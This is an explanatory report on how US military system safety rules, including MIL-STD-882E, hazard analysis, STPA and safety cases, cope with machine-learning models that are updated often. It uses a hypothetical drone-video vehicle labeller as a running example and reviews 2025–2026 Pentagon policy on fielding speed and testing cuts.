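The standard doesn't forbid such a function. Under its rule for unfinished work, the risk counts as High. Every learned function with enough control over a deadly outcome would then reach the approving official with the same rating, however well its developers had trained it. The official could still look at the test results, but the rating would no longer help in choosing between a good model and a poor one, and officials who see "High" on everything may stop paying attention to it.

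The chance of failure also depends on what the model sees in use. Suppose the labeller marks 1 in 10,000 civilian cars as military, but 1 in 100 tractors. In winter, when tractors are 1% of the traffic, its error rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. At harvest time, when tractors are 30% of the traffic, it is

0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.30 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0031

or about 1 in 325. If every such error led to an attack, the probability would go from Remote to Occasional and the risk from Serious to High, though nobody had touched the software.

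Ordinary software can behave like this too, as the Patriot's clock did on long runs. Once engineers knew of that flaw, they could calculate its effect after any number of hours, but they can't calculate from a model's parameters which farm vehicles will fool it. A few live trials can't replace that calculation. A month of them might support an upper limit of 1 in 200 on the failure rate. If each failure could kill someone, that limit would justify, at best, a probability rating of Occasional and therefore a risk rating of High.

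Even data from the field can mislead developers. Kroll and Berzins describe a program that recommends repairs to a vehicle engine. Technicians follow its advice, and developers use the records of their repairs to improve it. If the program recommends too much maintenance, the records will show successful repairs after heavy maintenance, and nobody will learn that less would have been enough. The labeller could go wrong in the same way if developers retrained it on labels that hurried operators had approved.

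Finally, engineers often can't trace a model's fault to one part. Under the standard's guidance, they should find software errors at the module level and link each safety-related function to the code that performs it. But a model might mislabel a tractor because of too few tractors in the training pictures, careless labelling, a dirty lens or paint applied by an enemy. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, lists eleven possible causes that arise before a model is deployed. Several can act together, and the resulting fault doesn't lie in any single parameter.

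This undermines the step in which engineers verify a repair. With the Patriot, they could show that the corrected program handled time properly. When developers retrain a labeller on more tractors, they can show that it now correctly labels the tractors they tested, but not that they have removed the cause of the error.

### What Navy and Army authors propose

Nagy, Sivapragasam and their colleague Loren Edwards tested the procedure on an invented programme. Two robots carry hazardous packages by separate routes and must hand them to one person at the same moment. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic accident. Near the meeting point, a neural network takes over steering and looks for the recipient's profile in a crowd that includes people who look similar. Most of its training images are synthetic.

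The first part of the software procedure still works for machine learning. In a functional hazard analysis, engineers list what a system does and ask what would happen if each function failed. Nagy and Sivapragasam found that the severity, the control category and the index come out the same whether or not a function has learned its behaviour. A robot that hands over the package wrongly does the same harm however its software was built. The procedure falls short only when engineers turn to the work required for that index.

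Their main remedy is to give the learned function less control. They want engineers to ask first whether the function needs to be learned. If engineers know every input and the right output for each, they should write ordinary code, and sometimes they can split a problem into smaller parts that ordinary code can handle. If the function must be learned, engineers should add a person or a conventional program to check it, or explain in writing why they can't. Without such a check, they should document the model's weaknesses and the source of its training data, and say whether outsiders will review them.

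For the vehicle labeller, a conventional program could measure each vehicle's length with a laser rangefinder and block the label "tank" on anything shorter than five metres. An engineer can read and test that rule, and a strange paint pattern won't affect it. A few independent checks like this might move the labeller from index 1 to index 2, which doesn't require code analysis.

The reasoning is partly sound, since a real safeguard makes an accident less likely whatever the model does. But a manager can also reach index 2 by overstating a weak safeguard, and so avoid the one task that nobody can do. Index 2 still calls for an analysis of the design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what analysing architecture, design or code would mean when the developer barely understands the network.

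They also offer a way to decide which functions need special attention. A function scores one point if developers built it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if they built it from a sample of the cases it will meet. One point is enough to qualify. Nearly every practical machine-learning model would score at least one, so the test separates learned functions from ordinary code but does little to identify which learned functions are dangerous. Their list of questions for the next stage, the analysis of each subsystem, may be more useful. For example, if a faulty connection could corrupt the data reaching the model, did the developers include corrupted data in its training? When Nagy and Sivapragasam published, the software for their invented programme was still unfinished, so they had no evidence that their questions help find faults other methods miss.

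Nagy later worked on the missing level-of-rigor tasks. Green describes fourteen of them, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. Each task is a set of questions about safety and reliability that developers must answer, and the tasks that apply depend on how much confidence the programme needs. These tasks are closer to what the standard lacks, because they give engineers a way to assess a system at index 1 other than reading code that contains no rules.

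Kroll and Berzins start with the tools that might supply evidence, including software analysis, simulation and mathematical proof. One promising approach is to limit what the model can do. If engineers can show that every output within certain limits is safe, they don't need to predict which one the model will produce. This works better for a robot arm that must stay inside a cage than for a labeller, because either of the labeller's two possible outputs is dangerous when applied in the wrong place. Kroll and Berzins also warn that such proofs depend on assumptions about the world that are hard to check and may stop being true.

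Kroll and Berzins don't think choosing a different kind of AI solves the problem. A labeller built from experts' rules about tracks and turrets would be easier to check against a specification, but its builders' assumptions would be harder to spot, and correcting them would mean changing the system itself. They find no complete way to assure the safety of either kind. Their most practical advice for a changing system is that any claim about how well a model represents the world should state the period for which it holds. For example, an approval of the labeller based on winter traffic would expire before the harvest.

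The Army's proposal comes from the safety office of its Aviation and Missile Command and was presented in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar hosted by DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. It covers systems built on logic and expert knowledge as well as machine learning. It proposes a wider scope of analysis and a closed loop, in which safety staff keep managing the risk instead of assessing it once.

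The office's reasoning begins with the pressures on its own staff as the Army buys more off-the-shelf systems, releases software continuously and separates software from the hardware it runs on, while losing experienced people and their institutional knowledge. In its presentation, the office criticizes the new policies for lacking detailed guidance and failing to address conflicts between their goals. A wider analysis would help with a hazard like the hurried operator, which nobody will find by studying the model alone, but it would also need more of the experienced staff the office says the Army is losing.

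### The revision that has not arrived

Pentagon officials have known about the gap for years. In January 2021 the headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor standard, MIL-STD-882F. Green quotes its cover letter as calling the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and gave contractors some AI safety tasks. The drafters also planned a criticality matrix and index for AI, parallel to those for software, but had not finished either.

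In February 2021, officials decided to set up a joint working group to consider the future of MIL-STD-882E. American law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical, so the group had to ask whether one could replace the military standard. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. It rejected that candidate in December 2022, partly because the candidate had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require an official's approval before people were exposed to a hazard.

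Change 1 followed on 27 September 2023. Hales lists its changes as the text on civilian harm and minor edits to wording and references. It was not the promised revision, and Hales lists nothing on machine learning. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard. If the working group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it, the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments and then start on an 882G.

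The 882F revision had not appeared by mid-2026, more than five years after the Air Force's draft, so the standard in force has no rules specific to machine learning. In September 2025 the Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page listed the update as work in progress and named AI among the challenges for the discipline. In June 2026 GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still marked that version as the most current.

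Programme managers can find some guidance outside the standard. The Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announced a guide that assesses the state of AI and offers safety principles for managing, designing and operating unmanned systems. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) suggests drawing on the car industry's safety standard, because the military standard gives little detail on which measures suit which level of risk.

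A manager could also adopt Nagy's tasks without waiting for 882F. The current standard allows a programme to use its own version of the software matrices if its service formally approves, and under the guidance that version should be at least as rigorous as the original. But a company has to perform the detailed analysis tasks, including the functional hazard analysis that the Navy proposals build on, only if they are specified in its contract. A manager who buys a commercial model without specifying them will have a weak claim to the results later.

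## What happens to hazard analysis when new software is fielded in weeks?

Hazard analysis can keep up with weekly releases of ordinary software, because engineers can usually work out which functions a change affects and repeat the analysis only for those. A new machine-learning model affects every function that uses it, so engineers have to test all of them again. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models leaves little time for this, and the Pentagon has cut the staff of the office that oversees its testing.

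### Fast releases and the official's signature

The Pentagon's main route for buying software quickly is the software acquisition pathway, which Congress ordered in 2019. A programme on this pathway must show a working first version within a year of starting to spend money, then deliver improvements at least once a year. Many teams release far more often through continuous delivery. Whenever a programmer submits a change, automated tools build the software, test it, scan it for security flaws and send it to users if it passes. Kessel Run, whose software scheduled the flights out of Kabul, works this way.

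Before any program runs on a military network, an official has to accept its security risk by signing an authorisation to operate. Signing for every release would take too long, so since 2022 the Pentagon has allowed standing authorisations. The official approves a team's way of building and monitoring software, and the team can then release new versions without asking again. These approvals deal with protection against intruders, so a model that labels tractors as tanks could pass every security check.

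The Pentagon's system safety standard has no standing approval of this kind, since an official accepts the risk of one specified configuration. A team that releases every two weeks therefore has to fit five tasks into each cycle:

1. A safety engineer compares the planned changes with the hazard log and picks out those that touch a safety-related function.
2. Engineers repeat the analysis and testing that the function's criticality index requires.
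3. They check that the existing safeguards still work.
4. The safety engineer judges whether the remaining risk is higher than the risk an official has already accepted. If it is, an official of the right rank must sign before the release.
5. After the release, the team adds the crews' reports to the log.

The fourth task is the most exposed to pressure. If a finding of higher risk requires a signature that takes three weeks, a team can meet its release date only by finding no increase. This can affect the result even when everyone is honest, because an engineer with two days to assess a doubtful change can decide that the doubt is small.

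The number of changes to assess will probably grow as AI writes more of the code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported on guidance for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September. Faster programming does not by itself speed up the safety engineer's five tasks.

### Small changes and new models

Small, frequent releases are often safer than large, infrequent ones. If a team makes 52 changes a year and releases them all together, a failure could come from any one of them or from an interaction between any of the 1,326 possible pairs. If the team releases one change a week and a failure appears within days, engineers can start by checking the latest change. They can also go back to the previous version and lose only a week's improvements.

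Users get repairs sooner too. If somebody discovers a fault at a random point in the release cycle, the next release is on average six months away in a yearly cycle and three or four days away in a weekly one. That difference could have mattered at Dhahran, where the Patriot's repair arrived a day late.

These advantages depend on knowing which parts of a system a change can affect. In well-organised code, an engineer can trace which functions use the altered lines and leave the rest alone. As negative flips show, nobody can do this for a retrained model. Adding 500 pictures of tractors to a training set of a million changes about 0.05% of the data, but it may change a larger share of the model's answers, including answers about things other than tractors.

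Much of a hazard analysis can still survive an update. For the model that labels vehicles in drone video, engineers could reuse the following parts:

| Part of the analysis | After a repair to ordinary code | After retraining the model | After a supplier's new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Check the functions that the repair touches | Mostly reusable | Search again, since crews may find new uses for it |
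| Severity of each accident | Reusable | Reusable | Reusable for the same tasks |
| Control category | Usually reusable | Recheck the operator's workload | Recheck the operator's workload |
| Safeguards outside the model | Check any that the repair touches | Check the connection to the model | Check the connection to the model |
| Test evidence | Retest the affected functions | Retest every function that uses the model | Retest every function that uses the model |
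| Risk acceptance | Stands if the risk has not risen | Uncertain until the tests are finished | Uncertain until the tests are finished |

The connection between a safeguard and the model is easy to overlook. For example, the conventional program that blocks the label "tank" on short vehicles may miss the label if the new model writes "main battle tank" instead. An engineer could discover this in an afternoon. Collecting new test evidence takes much longer, and a 30-day deadline restricts that work most.

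Replacing a whole model is not a small change, even when it happens often, so the case for small releases gives little support to doing it every month. Testers' workload also depends on the number of suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that on 1 May the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of leading AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight. If each supplier released a new model every two months, testers would receive 48 a year. If each evaluation took 30 days, about four would be under way at any time.

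### The January 2026 strategy

The 30-day target comes from the AI strategy memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, but an official could also read it as agreement among the Pentagon's offices. If Hegseth meant it in the researchers' sense, he judged delay more dangerous than a model that does the wrong thing, and he did not distinguish between a chatbot and a weapon.

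The strategy's wording leaves unclear whether testing is itself a "blocker", as critics often say it is. Hegseth called for the removal of "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, and hiring. Read literally, this means obstacles to getting tests done. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that the earlier items are such policies too. A programme manager in a hurry could use that reading to treat testing as a blocker.

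The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by an Act of Congress. The rules for hazard analysis are the Pentagon's own, so the board could apparently waive them. It can't waive the law that requires realistic trials of major weapons before full production, but many AI projects are too small for that law to cover. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and receives monthly reports on how fast the main projects are moving. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the Pentagon's AI office, which measures that speed, is now part of the same under secretary's organisation.

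Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it contributes to their missions. The unclassified text includes no measure of accidents or near misses. If a project leader delayed a release to investigate a crew's report, the next monthly figures would reflect the delay but not the benefit of investigating.

The strategy has serious arguments in its favor. Hegseth wanted operators' feedback "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Ding's accident cases support getting feedback quickly, because crews who are heard early can get dangerous designs changed. Hegseth also argued that commercial models are becoming smarter and more robust every day, so a force with an old model keeps faults its supplier has already corrected. New models are often better on average, though Xu and Wu found that each one they tested also did reliably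 worse on some questions.

Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but agree that many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal". They object that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it now lets through. They also point out that, even with rules removed, it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the main projects and by mid-August had said nothing about their status.

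### NSPM-11 asks for both

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". It also requires that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies carry out "rigorous" testing. It defines a robust system as one that keeps up its performance even outside its intended operating conditions, which would include snow for an image labeller trained on summer pictures.

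The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that personnel depend on. The clause followed a Pentagon dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its Claude model, so it was probably aimed at suppliers who might restrict a system or switch it off. It could also help safety staff, because an unannounced update would break the same rule if it were "material", a word the memorandum doesn't define. A programme manager would be wise to define it in the contract by how much the model's answers change.

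In a memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The Pentagon acts through the director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in signals intelligence and computer security, so the methods may cover attacks better than accidents. Two White House officials review the methods, which are then published only "where appropriate", so the public may never learn what they contain or whether the agencies met the deadline. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include unintentional loss of performance and technical malfunctions, but its public sections never use the term.

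Kane and Chaudhry are broadly right that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. It assigns particular documents to particular officials but puts nobody in charge of the whole, and a proposed test range for AI depends on Congress providing funds. The memorandum's public text sets no deadline for putting new models into use, although Kane and Chaudhry say it requires this within a month. The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy. A manager who wanted more time for tests could reasonably cite the memorandum, which is later and has higher authority.

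### Is delay the greater risk?

Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater risk can be put as a comparison. Let b be the harm that a new version would prevent each day, and t the length of the review in days. Waiting then costs b × t. Let p be the chance that the new version has a serious fault, c the chance that the review would catch it, and H the harm the fault would do before somebody withdrew the version. The review is worth the wait if

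p × c × H > b × t

Everything depends on what the system does and on what the unit would use in the meantime.

A short review is enough for an office assistant that only drafts text. Its faults usually do little harm, because someone reads the draft and the supplier can restore the old model centrally. A long review would waste more time than it saved. If a new model saved each of the Pentagon's 500,000 or so daily chatbot users one minute a day, a 30-day delay would waste 250,000 hours of work. A short review may not be enough once an assistant can act without anyone reading its output first. The January strategy includes a project to spread AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks themselves, through the Pentagon's office work. An agent that orders the wrong spare parts can ground aircraft.

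A targeting aid has more to lose on both sides. Kane and Chaudhry write that in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude through the Maven system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose an aid handles 1,000 targets a day and gets 20 of them wrong, and that a new model would get only 18 wrong. A ten-day review would then cost 20 extra errors:

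2 × 10 = 20

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the new model has a hidden fault that adds 50 errors a day, that the review would catch half of such faults, and that crews would otherwise take 20 days to notice. The review would prevent 50 errors on average:

0.1 × 0.5 × (50 × 20) = 50

On these figures the review is clearly worthwhile. But if crews noticed the fault in five days instead of 20, the review would prevent only 12.5 errors, and an immediate release would be better. How fast a unit can detect and withdraw a bad model therefore matters as much as how fast it can install a new one, but the strategy sets a target only for installation.

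For weapons, the comparison can go either way. Imagine a base where drones kill one soldier every ten weeks on average, and a new automatic gun that would stop them all. A four-week review costs 0.4 lives. Suppose one such gun in 20 has a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard, and the review catches half of these faults. It then saves 0.25 lives:

0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25

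The base should install the gun at once, perhaps with an order to switch it off when friendly helicopters are near. Next year the supplier offers an update. The old gun already stops nine drones out of ten, so the update can prevent only a tenth of the original deaths, and delaying it four weeks for review would lead to 0.04 expected deaths. If the chance of a fault is the same, the review would now save about six times as many lives as the delay would lose. If the enemy changes its drones so that the old gun misses most of them, the case for installing the update quickly becomes stronger again.

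All these numbers are invented, and real officials would struggle to estimate some of them, but the comparison still shows a weakness in the argument for speed. Delay is most dangerous when troops have no protection or when their current system has a known, deadly fault. Troops waiting for a routine update still have a working system, so they lose only the difference between the two versions. The 30-day rule also applies to updates, where the argument for speed is usually weakest.

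Hegseth applied the argument to a stronger case. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 5 November that covers counter-drone equipment, whether or not it uses machine learning. The memorandum followed a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote. Officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones.

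Recording the losses from delay is a good idea, though the system safety standard doesn't require it. It would give officials an estimate of b × t, which they usually lack. But reports to the task force will show that a reviewer said no without showing any accident the refusal prevented. Reviewers could partly correct this by logging each fault they find and the harm it could have done. Without such a log, even a good review will look in the written record as if it did nothing but cause delay.

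### The test office after the cuts

The review in these examples catches half of the serious faults. How many a real review catches depends on who carries it out. Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The armed services run most trials themselves, while the office sets the rules, including the 2024 manual on testing AI, and oversees the trials of important programmes.

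On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered a deep cut to the Pentagon's testing office. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the expected saving as more than $300 million a year. Members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind these figures in an August 2026 letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published.

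GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives figures for the office before and after the order:

| | Before the cut | After the cut | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes overseen | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) | – |

The starting figure for staff is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites the same GAO report for a figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. All the accounts give 30 as the number remaining. By GAO's table, the number of programmes per post rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to just under four if the list has stayed at 173. The office has recovered somewhat, partly because it watches fewer programmes. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or merger, so the cuts do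 not explain the whole fall in their number.

GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These are the opinions of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not link the cuts to any accident. Other findings depend less on opinion. When the order stopped a support contract, the office lost access to test data for about two months, and it also lost secure rooms that staff need for classified work.

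*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Pentagon oversight office was monitoring only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to monitor more of them. Staff also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the services might use the pathway to avoid certain tests.

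Involving testers earlier could save time without weakening the tests, because testers who help plan an update can prepare cases before the model arrives. In a separate report in December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's rules for its two largest weapons-buying pathways mostly did not require this early involvement. GAO noted that the Pentagon fully accepted seven of that report's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. According to the letter from Warren and her colleagues, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026.

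The public can now see less of the test results. According to the letter, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. Terrill (2026) confirmed the removal a month later in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Those reports were among the few places where outsiders, including engineers at other suppliers, could read how a weapon had failed its trials.

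*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by congressional auditors in which Pentagon officials said that AI projects do not always keep closely to the department's own guidelines. The surveyed projects included weapons that recognise targets. A waiver from the Barrier Removal Board leaves a record that somebody decided to drop a rule, but when a project ignores a rule without one, the official who accepts the risk may not know.

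### Directive 3000.09 and the defence bills

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. It also requires testers to rerun software tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new version, and requires a review every year after that. In early December the 2023 version still appeared to be in force.

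The 2023 directive was not written with suppliers' monthly releases in mind, so a rewrite could improve it. A rewrite could also weaken the duty to retest. Senator Ruben Gallego raised that possibility in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing (Gallego, 2026).

Congress has passed a law on the test office's funding, but by the summer it had not settled rules for the weapons. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The members who wrote to Hegseth in August said the office was failing to do them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft for 2027 that would turn the directive's review process into law. Weapons would need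 a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The House committee's shorter draft mostly tells the Pentagon to update the directive itself.

The main practical advantage of the Senate text is that the Barrier Removal Board could not set aside a rule in an Act of Congress. The rule would also need people to enforce it. The draft requires the test office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

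## Which safety methods cope with a system that keeps changing?

The safety methods that cope best with frequent updates deal with the people and equipment around the model. A limit enforced outside the model works whichever version is running, and rules about who may release or withdraw an update still apply when the parameters change. Methods that rely on evidence about the model itself, such as safety cases, need new evidence after each update.

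### Accidents without a broken part

In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that the system could not recognise a lorry crossing its path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. No part of the car had to break for the crash to happen, and Dobbe uses it to explain Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not a part breaks.

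Leveson uses "control" to mean anything that keeps a system out of a dangerous state, such as a brake, a program, an operator, a contract or a law. Every controller, human or machine, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to see the results, and an accurate picture of the system it controls. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when that picture no longer matches the system.

An update to the model that labels vehicles in drone video can make the operator's understanding of it out of date overnight. Engineers who search for broken parts will find none. In 2020, Caspers urged the Pentagon to base its safety policies on whole systems.

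### STPA on a vehicle labeller

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns Leveson's theory into a procedure. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes four steps, which engineers repeat over a system's life.

Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the vehicle labeller, the losses include civilians killed in a mistaken attack and soldiers killed by a tank the labeller missed. The matching hazards are a civilian vehicle labelled "military" and a tank with no label. The engineers also draw a boundary around what they can control, which includes the choice of model version but not enemy camouflage.

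Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. A diagram for the labeller would include:

- the supplier, which trains the model and offers new versions
- a local test team, which tries each version on pictures from the unit's own area and cameras
- an approving officer, who releases updates to the units and withdraws them
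- the commander, who decides on which missions crews may use the labeller
- the operator, who nominates vehicles for attack
- the model, which labels them.

Crews' reports, test results and the supplier's notes on each version travel back up the diagram. A gap in the diagram already reveals a problem. For example, if crews' reports go only to the supplier, the approving officer can't see that a version is failing. The model's place in the diagram may also change. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out that an AI adviser becomes a controller when an organisation requires people to follow its advice, and the same is true when an operator has no time to check the advice.

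In the third step, engineers take each action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities:

| How the action is unsafe | Releasing an update | Rolling back to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The old model stays in use after the enemy brings in a tank it can't recognise | A faulty version stays in use because nobody has authority to withdraw it |
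| Someone takes it when it creates a hazard | A version that fails in snow goes to a brigade in the north | The restored version can't recognise the enemy's new tank |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The officer releases the update before local tests finish | The officer rolls back a week after crews first report errors |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Installation stops halfway, so neighbouring units have different versions | A temporary return to the old model continues long after a repair is ready |

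Finally, engineers work out how each unsafe action could happen. An officer might release an update before local tests finish because superiors track deployment speed every month and nobody tracks the tests. The officer might see "tests passed" on the supplier's report and assume that it covers the local tests. Or the model might run on the supplier's computers and change there automatically, without the officer's involvement. Engineers use these scenarios to write requirements. The labeller should not load any version until the test team has entered a result, and the contract should forbid the supplier from replacing the model automatically.

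Rollback can also be late for other reasons. Operators may think the mistakes are their own. Their reports may omit the version number, so nobody sees that the errors began with the update. The unit may have deleted the old model. Withdrawing a version may require a general's signature, even though a major could approve its installation. The programme could record the version number with every report, keep the old model on the same computer, and let a duty officer withdraw an update immediately, without approval.

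None of these requirements refers to the model's parameters, so most of the analysis is still valid when the next version arrives. But STPA doesn't estimate how often the labeller will be wrong. American officials need a risk level before they can accept a risk under their system safety standard, so somebody still has to run tests to determine it.

### What happened when machine-learning teams tried it

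Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three AI systems: a simple statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and programs that artists use to make images from text. They could search for unsafe actions with little change to the method, but one group of causes was new to them. With retraining, updates and wider use, a system's abilities had changed faster than its safeguards. They write that traditional STPA doesn't usually cover this because it assumes a system's abilities are fixed.

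The analysis also found that a baby could die because a doctor misunderstood the alarm, even if the sepsis model scored well. A test of the model alone would miss this hazard. But one researcher led all three analyses, and the results of STPA depend on who does it. The paper recommends that several analysts work separately and compare their lists. The method is also slow at first. For the insulin system, the lead author met researchers every month for eight months.

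People who build AI products liked the method's structure and doubted that their employers would use it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about STPA and about failure mode and effects analysis, an older method. In the older method, engineers list the ways each part can fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. If the labeller sometimes marks tractors as tanks, they might score that failure

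9 × 3 × 7 = 189

An update could raise the likelihood from 3 to 8 and the total to 504, but nobody would know until someone tested the new model on tractors.

The practitioners thought both methods would make their work more systematic. They noticed that STPA, unlike failure mode analysis, offers an organised way to think about how people use a system, but they expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. A product manager said the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Several practitioners also asked how either method could work on a language model with no defined use. These are first impressions from 30 people, none of them safety engineers, in interviews about social and ethical harm. The interviewers spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it.

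Some of the people interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), a study funded by the US Department of Defense, complained that hazard analysis couldn't keep up with the pace of development. The researchers approached 37 people and interviewed eight. One had designed a new hazard analysis method for a company, which valued the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that as soon as you finish reviewing a system you have to start again. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets that they updated by hand, which made it hard to link a hazard to the version of the system it came from. Eight interviews can't show how common these problems are, but a unit that receives a new model every month would probably have all of them.

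### Safety cases and the claims an update breaks

A safety case for the labeller would start with a broad claim, such as "crews can use this labeller safely on surveillance missions", and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their running example is a self-driving vehicle, but the templates apply to other systems that include machine learning.

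One template, which deals entirely with change, divides the claim that a system will stay safe into three parts: the agreed changes are the right ones, engineers will make and install them correctly, and the organisation has adequate arrangements for handling change. Engineers using the template also compare the risk of updating with the risk of not updating, since the current version may have a serious flaw.

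The templates require engineers to write down "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. For a retrained model, one defeater is that the new tests may not be enough to reveal unwanted behaviour. If the evidence doesn't resolve a defeater, the defeater stays in the diagram where the approving official can see it, which is an advantage over a test report that gives only a pass result.

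Suppose the labeller's case has five claims, and the supplier sends a new model:

- "The model is right at least 95% of the time in each kind of weather" loses its support at once, because the evidence describes another model.
- "The training pictures cover the places where crews will use it" loses its support unless the supplier explains what data it used.
- "Operators can spot its mistakes" becomes doubtful, because the mistakes may be different ones.
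- "A separate program blocks the label 'tank' on short vehicles" still holds if the program can read the new model's labels.
- "The unit can restore the previous version within an hour" needs a new rehearsal, because the previous version is no longer the same one.

Engineers can keep the safety case current by recording which version of the system each piece of evidence came from. Software can then flag every claim that rests on evidence from an old version, so the official can see what is missing before approving the new one. Bloomfield and colleagues advise planning the new evidence before making the change, rather than assembling it afterwards. They expect tests to show that a retrained model performs as well as the old one. For the labeller, those tests should compare averages and also count negative flips, which are inputs the old model labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

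The available evidence may also support much less than people hope. In one of the templates' examples, a self-driving car's safety drivers had to take over 110 times in 1.4 million miles. That record supports only the claim that the car crashes at most 89 times per million miles, apparently because the calculation counts every takeover as a possible crash. Ordinary American cars crash about twice per million miles. An honestly written safety case can make this gap obvious, but the Nimrod's safety case showed that such documents can also become mere paperwork.

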